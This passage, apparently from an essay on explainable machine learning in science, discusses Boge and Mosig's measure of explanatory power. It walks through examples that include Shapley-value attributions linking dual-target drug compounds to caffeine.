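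It ranges from 1, when *H* explains *e* perfectly, to −1, when *H* would perfectly explain its absence.

Suppose the grower thinks the fungus and the spots are equally likely to be the cause of the illness. Both hypotheses fit her 1,000 plants, and no number of further correct predictions about untouched plants could tell her which is right. She removes the spots from some ill plants, and the plants stay ill. This result had a 95 per cent chance if the fungus is the cause and a 5 per cent chance if the spots are. The probability of the fungus hypothesis rises from 0.5 to 0.95, and its power is (0.95 − 0.05) / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.9. The probability of the spots hypothesis falls to 0.05, and its power is −0.9.

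Boge and Mosig judge three examples from the life sciences by this standard. In one, researchers used tissue staining to confirm that a network's heatmaps picked out tumours. This explained the network's output but taught them nothing new about cancer. In another, heatmaps for a particular kind of tumour matched its known mechanism, but the researchers had used that mechanism to interpret the heatmaps, so the match was not a new test of the mechanism.

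Their best example comes from drug research. In *Explainable machine learning predictions of dual-target compounds reveal characteristic structural features*, Feldmann, Philipps and Bajorath (2021) wanted to know why some compounds act on two targets in the body when similar ones act on only one. An earlier study had found no structural feature that distinguishes such compounds in general, since models trained on one pair of targets usually did no better than guessing on another. Feldmann and colleagues therefore looked for features that matter for particular pairs.

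They trained models that combine many decision trees to tell dual-target compounds from single-target ones. They then calculated Shapley values, a form of feature attribution that measures how much each feature changes a prediction, averaged over combinations of the other features. When they marked the most important features on drawings of the molecules, the features often formed a recognisable piece of the molecule. In two compounds, that piece was caffeine. A few single-target compounds also contained caffeine, and the models misclassified almost all of them, which is further evidence that the models were using it.

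Up to this point, the result was about the models. Combined with some knowledge of chemistry, it suggested the hypothesis that the compounds act on both targets because their structure contains caffeine. Feldmann and colleagues searched the literature and found a 2008 study of a clearly different group of caffeine derivatives, which acted on both the enzyme monoamine oxidase B and the adenosine A2A receptor. Boge and Mosig conclude that the only reasonable explanation left is that dual-target behaviour really is connected with caffeine.

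The literature search was a real test, because the other derivatives might have acted on only one target. But it is better evidence that caffeine is associated with dual-target activity than that caffeine causes it, since something else that the caffeine compounds have in common might be responsible. Some single-target compounds also contain caffeine, which suggests that it isn't enough by itself, unless nobody had tested those compounds on the other target. Boge and Mosig propose a stronger test, in which chemists would alter the caffeine part of a compound and see whether the compound still acts on both targets. If it did, caffeine would probably be only a sign of a dual-target compound and not the cause of its activity.
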